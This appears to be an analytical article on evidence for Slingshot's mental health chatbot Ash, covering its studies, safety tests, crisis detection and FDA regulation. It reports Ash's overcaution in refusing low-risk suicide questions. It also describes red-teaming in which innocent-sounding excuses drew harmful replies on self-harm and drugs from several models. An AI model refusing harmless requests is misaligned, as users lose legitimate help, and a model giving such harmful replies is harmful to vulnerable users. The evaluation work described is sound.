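Ash, a chatbot made by Slingshot, which Insel advises, has a different sort of evidence behind it. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) posted *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health* in November as a preprint, a paper that has not yet been peer reviewed. Hull leads clinical research at Slingshot, and another author, Patricia Arean, sat on the company's advisory board with Insel. The corresponding author, Matteo Malgaroli, works at New York University (NYU).

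Researchers followed 305 American adults who had responded to Meta advertisements for Ash between May and September 2025. Everyone scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or on the GAD-7, a seven-item anxiety questionnaire. Average depression scores fell from 15.5 to 10.8 after six weeks and 10.2 after ten. Anxiety scores fell from 13.1 to 9.5 and then 9.4. Users also reported less loneliness and more time spent with other people. However, 48% of them belonged to a group whose symptoms hardly changed.

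This was a single-arm study, and Hull and colleagues acknowledge that spontaneous remission or a placebo effect might explain the improvement. They reply that it exceeded published estimates of both, which suggests that Ash may have contributed. But those estimates come from other people in other circumstances, and a different benchmark suggests a much smaller effect. PHQ-9 scores fell by 4.2 points in eight weeks in Therabot's waiting group, which was also recruited through Meta advertisements and had no chatbot. Ash's users improved by 5.3 points in ten weeks. If they would otherwise have improved as much as Therabot's waiting group did, Ash contributed about 1 point. That comparison could also be wrong in either direction. Other treatment may also have helped, since 36% of Ash's users took psychiatric medication and 24% were in psychotherapy.

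The choice of participants probably also made Ash look more effective. The researchers reviewed 1,808 user records but included only people who had completed at least one follow-up questionnaire, so the results left out anyone who gave up before then. The Hemingway Report's *Reflections on Slingshot's Real World Study* notes that even among the 305 included, 47% did not complete every assessment, and the researchers had to estimate the missing scores. The newsletter's author is a consultant to Slingshot, and he too concluded that the study can't show Ash caused the improvement.

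In weeks seven to ten, 43% of participants still held sessions with Ash. This figure is not comparable with the low retention figures for ordinary apps, which include people who installed an app and never came back. A later study of Ash, *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), found that its participants used Ash more than a random sample of users did. Hull and colleagues point out that some people leave because they feel better, but only 22% of those who stopped before week six had improved before stopping.

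Among the users who improved, those who used the chatbot more had larger falls in depression. This pattern is hard to interpret because the researchers had sorted people into improvers and non-responders partly by those same depression scores. After the Limbic trial, there is also less reason to assume that the extra use caused the larger falls.

The safety claims rest on two checks. In the first, the researchers gave the model ten test prompts about problems such as delusions and suicidal thoughts, 100 times each. It responded acceptably 87.7% of the time, and Ash's safety filters blocked all the failures. In real use, the filters flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions as possible crises, and a check of 1,200 random sessions found none that they had missed. This is reassuring, but finding none in 1,200 is still statistically compatible with about 17 missed crises among all the sessions. The study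 also excluded people with psychosis, severe addiction or active suicidal thoughts, for whom a bad reply would be most dangerous. The preprint's later title, *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, drops the word "safe".

*Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (September 2026) did include a comparison group. It found that active Ash users reported better health and better functioning at work than people who had registered but were not active. According to the paper, the difference can't be interpreted causally, because people had selected themselves into the two groups.

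### From therapy to wellbeing

Slingshot AI had made much stronger claims before any of these results were public. Its July 2025 press release, *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy*, included a supporting quotation from Insel. He said that innovations like Ash "hold promise" and described an intervention "trained to deliver high-quality, evidence-based therapy". Read literally, the second phrase describes only how Ash was trained. A chatbot can learn techniques that work for human therapists and still not help anyone, but few readers of a press release would notice the difference. The release mentioned 50,000 beta users but gave no symptom scores.

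By October Insel sounded less sure. He named Ash as an attempt to build a chatbot that was both engaging and challenging. Maybe specialized models would succeed, he wrote, but "that's a lot of maybes". He mentioned Ash's 100,000 hours of psychotherapy training data but no results from users. The preprint came out the following month.

Slingshot AI dropped the therapy label in September 2025. In slides on the FDA's website, the company calls Ash a "consumer wellbeing app" for "daily struggles like stress, relationships, and more". The same slides cite the research with NYU, although that study admitted only people with at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety. The old label may have affected the study's results by raising the hopes of participants who joined after the July launch.

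## Safety tests and the dispute over clinical validation, 2026

In January 2026, Slingshot released a study of how Ash responds to people at risk of suicide or self-harm. Insel wrote about it on his Substack the same day, and MindSite News republished his column on 9 February. He called the evidence on effectiveness thin but said the concerns about safety seemed "overwhelming". He expected some chatbot users to die by suicide, as some therapy patients do, so he didn't think such deaths could settle whether chatbots make things better or worse.

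He also thought chatbots might soon overtake therapists. About 36 million American adults were in outpatient therapy, he wrote, and roughly 28 million Americans used ChatGPT for psychological help. The second figure is shaky because it depends on the assumption that 20% of ChatGPT's users want such help, and in October he had put a similar share at 10%. In *Your New Therapist*, an April 2026 KFF Health News article, he said OpenAI's engineers had told him 5% to 10%. At those rates, the American total would be about 7 to 14 million.

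### How Ash and ChatGPT responded to dangerous requests

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compared Ash with three of OpenAI's general-purpose models. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot. Part of the study was red-teaming, which tests whether a system responds safely to dangerous or misleading requests. The researchers took 30 prompts about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and drug use from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. They put each prompt to each model 100 times, then followed up with an innocent-sounding excuse for asking. Another AI model judged whether the replies were harmful.

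| Model | Harmful replies, all topics | After the excuse | Suicide and self-harm only | After the excuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ash | 6.2% | 12.3% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5 | 20.3% | 30.7% | 12.0% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 52.0% | 68.7% | 44.0% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.7% | 39.3% | 29.0% | 23.0% |

Insel reported the first-column figures for Ash and GPT-5.2, 6% and 42%. He thought a specialized model should be expected to do better, and compared using a general-purpose model as a therapist to performing surgery with a Swiss Army knife. But GPT-5 is as general as its successors, and on the first request it gave harmful replies less than half as often as they did. After the testers added the excuse, Ash was only 3 points better than GPT-5 on suicide and self-harm. Insel also wrote that today's models are the worst anyone will ever see, but in this test GPT-5 was the safest of OpenAI's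 three models, though it was the oldest.

The figures for GPT-5.2 need checking. Insel wrote that harmful responses increased after the excuse, and Stamatis and colleagues also describe a general increase, but their counts show a small fall for GPT-5.2. The significance tests printed beside those counts don't match them, but would fit harmful response rates of about 61% before the excuse and 74% after it. If the counts are wrong, Ash's lead over GPT-5.2 was larger than Insel reported.

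Ash's caution also makes it avoid direct answers to low-risk questions. In another test, the researchers asked 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had ranked by risk. Ideally a chatbot would answer the harmless ones and decline the dangerous ones. GPT-5 always answered directly in the lowest-risk group, and its rate fell steadily to zero in the highest. Ash almost never answered dangerous questions, but it answered directly only 5% of the time in the lowest-risk group, which included questions about national statistics, and 27% of the time in the next group, which included one about helping a suicidal friend. Stamatis and colleagues credit Ash with adjusting its directness to risk more appropriately, but GPT-5 did better on that point in their own results.

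GPT-5 was not always safe, since it directly answered a third of the questions in the second-highest risk group. GPT-5.1 directly answered 79% of them, and Ash answered none. These results are hard to reconcile with Insel's summary that all the models performed well on direct questions about suicide, although all of them scored at least 98.9% on two easier safety tests.

The researchers tested OpenAI's models through its developer interface, not through ChatGPT. They tested Ash without the separate safety filters that protect its users, which made the test harder for Ash. Repeating each prompt 100 times gives a precise estimate for that prompt, but 30 prompts are a small sample of what distressed people might ask.

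OpenAI has since replaced all three models. In August, Axios' *Study* (2026) reported on a test in which Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations. The leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions, so Insel's optimism about newer models looks better supported over this longer period. But most were too willing to help with farewell notes and suicide-related creative writing, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. A test of single, explicit requests would probably miss this problem.

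### What 20,000 real conversations can show

Slingshot also examined 20,000 conversations with users who had agreed to share them. Ash has two safeguards. The conversational model can direct a user to crisis services, and a separate classifier reads the user's messages and displays a banner with crisis resources when it confirms a risk. For the study, the researchers built a separate AI judge that read every transcript four times for signs of suicide or self-harm risk. Clinical psychologists then reviewed the conversations that the judge had flagged but the classifier had not.

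| | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged by the AI judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of these, caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Risk confirmed by clinicians | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| No crisis resources given | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The 0.38% failure rate Insel gives is 3 divided by 800. But the 800 include 264 conversations in which clinicians found no risk, and these don't belong in the denominator of a miss rate. No clinician checked the 456 that both programs had flagged. If all 456 were high-risk, there were 536 high-risk conversations, and the classifier missed 80 of them, or 15%. Ash's conversational model made up for 77 of those misses, so the whole system failed in 3 of 536, or 0.6%. If only half of the 456 were high-risk, the rates would be 26% for the classifier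 and 1% for the system. The case for having two safeguards is strong on either assumption.

The clean result in December is weaker than it looks. Between September and December, the researchers raised the threshold for sending a conversation to clinicians from one flag in the judge's four readings to three, so clinicians saw fewer borderline conversations.

The 19,200 conversations that the judge didn't flag leave much more uncertainty. If one in 1,000 of them contained a risk that Ash failed to address, there would be about 19 more failures, and the system's failure rate would rise from 0.6% to about 4%. Clinicians could have reduced this uncertainty by reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations. Insel acknowledged that the judge might have missed episodes of self-harm or suicide and called the reported figures a lower bound. The researchers also did not follow users to see whether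 any later came to harm. They did not count false alarms or look for other dangers, such as Ash reinforcing a delusion.

Insel found the results reassuring compared with human care. By his account, about half of those who kill themselves were receiving mental health treatment at the time, and most had denied suicidal intent when asked. He conceded there was no "apples-to-apples comparison". Trained clinicians do miss suicidal patients, but these figures don't measure how often a therapist would have missed the risks in these conversations, and people in treatment are at higher risk to begin with.

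### Does a crisis link help?

All three known failures involved self-harm, not suicide. In one, Ash helped a user through an urge to self-harm without giving a hotline number, and the user later wrote in a feedback box that the urge had gone away. The study counted this as a failure, but would have counted it as a success if Ash had given the number and the user had ignored it.

Insel criticized this standard in the same column, though he didn't apply the criticism to Slingshot's figures. He wrote that showing a link to 988 or another crisis line had become the "gold standard" for a safe response, but that little data suggests it works. He knew of one study of uptake, by Koko. About a third of users said they would follow through, but nobody verified how many did, and Insel thought the true share was probably far lower. The study also showed a promising way to increase uptake. Slingshot's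 0.6% is therefore the rate at which Ash failed to offer crisis resources, and the share of users who didn't get help may be much higher.

A chatbot can also refer someone for help and then stop encouraging them to talk. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026) found in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* that one language model, OLMo-2-32b, became less likely to invite further conversation as users showed more signs of risk. This is the opposite of good clinical practice, and the researchers warned that users could feel dismissed or abandoned. They could only suggest that other models might do the same.

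Insel wanted chatbots to have "intelligent off-ramps" that take people to help instead of just recommending it. His examples were direct handoffs to crisis services, navigators who schedule appointments, and alerts to a human when someone is at high risk. He argued that because focused psychotherapies for suicidal thoughts already exist, the difficulty is getting people to them in time. He suggested that chatbots might become the "front door" to the mental health system. In a KFF poll, however, nearly 60% of adults who had used a chatbot for mental health didn't follow up with a professional, though some of them presumably didn't need to.

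He gave no evidence that handoffs produce better outcomes than links do, though this would be one of the easier claims to test. A company could randomly assign at-risk users to see the usual link or an offer of direct transfer, then count how many reached a counsellor. It could keep updating the chatbot during the trial, because both groups would get the same updates. Finding out whether fewer people harmed themselves would require far more users and a way to follow them afterwards.

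### The missing disclosure

When Insel disclosed his role at Slingshot in October 2025, he devoted only one sentence to Ash. In his February column, he compares Ash with a competitor at length, using Slingshot's own data, and concludes that developers can build something safer than the general-purpose models. Neither the republished text nor the biographical note beneath it repeats the disclosure.

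People who read only the MindSite version of the column were not told about Insel's tie, which they needed to know to weigh his statement that the data were reassuring. The omission doesn't show that he hid anything. He had made the tie public only months before, and the column first appeared on Substack, so a disclosure outside the main text could have been lost when it was republished. He also wrote the column on the day the study came out, before outside researchers had much chance to examine it.

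### What regulators and other evaluators ask for

Three months before MindSite republished the column, outside advisers to the FDA had discussed a more demanding standard for a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee wanted developers to choose outcomes suited to the condition, recruit people like the eventual users, and account for missed cases and adverse events. Members doubted that waiting lists were ideal controls and said the relationship between engagement and clinical outcomes might not be well understood.

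The committee was more cautious about a chatbot that could diagnose and treat people without a clinician. It wanted independent investigators to test such a product in high-quality trials over a substantial period. Members also discussed whether developers should have to show that it performs as well as a version with human involvement. The Therabot trial used a waiting list as its control and lasted eight weeks, and the main Ash study had no comparison group, so neither would meet this standard.

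The committee can only advise, and its advice covers medical devices. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) states that, at the time of the meeting, the agency had authorized more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health. Slingshot AI sells Ash as a wellbeing app. Thomas Hull, a co-author of both Ash studies, represented the company at the hearing, and the company disclosed his salary and equity stake in its slides. Hull urged the committee not to support overly prescriptive new rules for low-risk wellness products.

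The psychiatrist John Torous asked Hull how the company separates wellness from medical use. Hull said that Ash repeatedly tells users it can't diagnose them and that they must pair it with professional care. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research nonprofit, argued that the distinction was flawed because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Slingshot's later study supports her argument, since clinicians confirmed a risk of suicide or self-harm in 80 conversations with this wellbeing app, and the true number in the sample may well have been above 500.

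Torous (2025) argued that turning wellness products into psychiatric tools will require clinical research and integration into care, as well as advances in AI. He also told KFF Health News that people who wrongly believe they have received treatment may delay getting it.

In a panel discussion described in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin*, Mindstrong founder Dagum distinguished a consumer market with mixed evidence from a regulated market with rigorous trials, modelled on drug development. He endorsed trials even though Mindstrong had started selling before it published. He thought the regulated market would stall unless the FDA provided a path to approval and public insurance paid for the products. PHTI already evaluates other digital products against comparison groups, but its review left out AI chatbots.

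Insel set no threshold of this kind in February. He called a developer's own safety data reassuring, whereas the FDA's advisers wanted independent investigators. But he didn't treat Ash's safety results as evidence that it works. In April he said he was worried that "there's just no framework for any of this". In the same article, Charlotte Blease, who specializes in trial design for digital health products, blamed the lack of good trials on the FDA's failure to tell developers how to test chatbots. A spokesperson for the US health department replied that companies must already show reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness before marketing products the FDA regulates.

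### Trials before release or continuous evaluation

Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, argued at the FDA hearing that trials should come before authorization. He said the agency too often approves products and evaluates the problems later. Once it has authorized a chatbot, he argued, the company may use that decision to defend itself, and people harmed by the product will find it harder to get redress. Zuckerman also wanted randomized trials, and doubted that an understaffed agency could monitor products after release. She thought people who avoid therapy were unlikely to heed warning labels.

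There are good reasons to require evidence before regulators let a developer sell a chatbot. A company that already has millions of users has less incentive to run a trial that might embarrass it, and users who have come to depend on a chatbot may suffer if a regulator withdraws it.

The argument for continuous evaluation is that models change quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 between August and December 2025. In Slingshot's test, the share of harmful replies was 20% for GPT-5, 52% for GPT-5.1 and 43% for GPT-5.2, so GPT-5's result was a poor guide to how its successors would perform. Executives told KFF Health News that smaller apps run on models from OpenAI and other developers, so a supplier's update could alter a product that its seller had tested carefully.

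Leo Celi and a colleague from MIT proposed that the FDA require companies to give outside researchers an interface for testing their models. The researchers would simulate users in crisis and could repeat the tests as often as they liked, without using patient data. Stamatis and colleagues also prefer continuous checks to a single certification. Slingshot has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its test results for OpenAI's models support it.

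However, such tests examine replies, and a chatbot could give safe replies for years without making anyone less depressed, so Insel's doubts about effectiveness would remain. Frequent testing also cannot fully replace trials in assessing safety, because some harms, such as dependence, develop over months and may not appear in any single conversation.

The FDA partly addresses the problem of updates with predetermined change control plans. The developer sets out in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will check them, so that it doesn't need a new review for each one. Abrams similarly wanted regulators to examine, before approval, how a model's behaviour might drift. These plans work best for changes a developer can foresee. A company that replaces its whole underlying model has arguably built a new product, and the old trial may no longer apply.

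One committee member asked how often a constantly changing system should be revalidated. Miguel Amador, an executive at a digital health company, answered that independent bodies should take part in the monitoring, but the FDA's summary records no interval. The schedule could depend on how long each kind of test takes. Outside researchers could repeat a red-teaming exercise before every release, and a jump like the one from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 would be a reason to delay the release. Randomized trials are too slow for that, so regulators could reserve them for the first version and for later changes to the model or treatment large enough to cast doubt on the earlier results.
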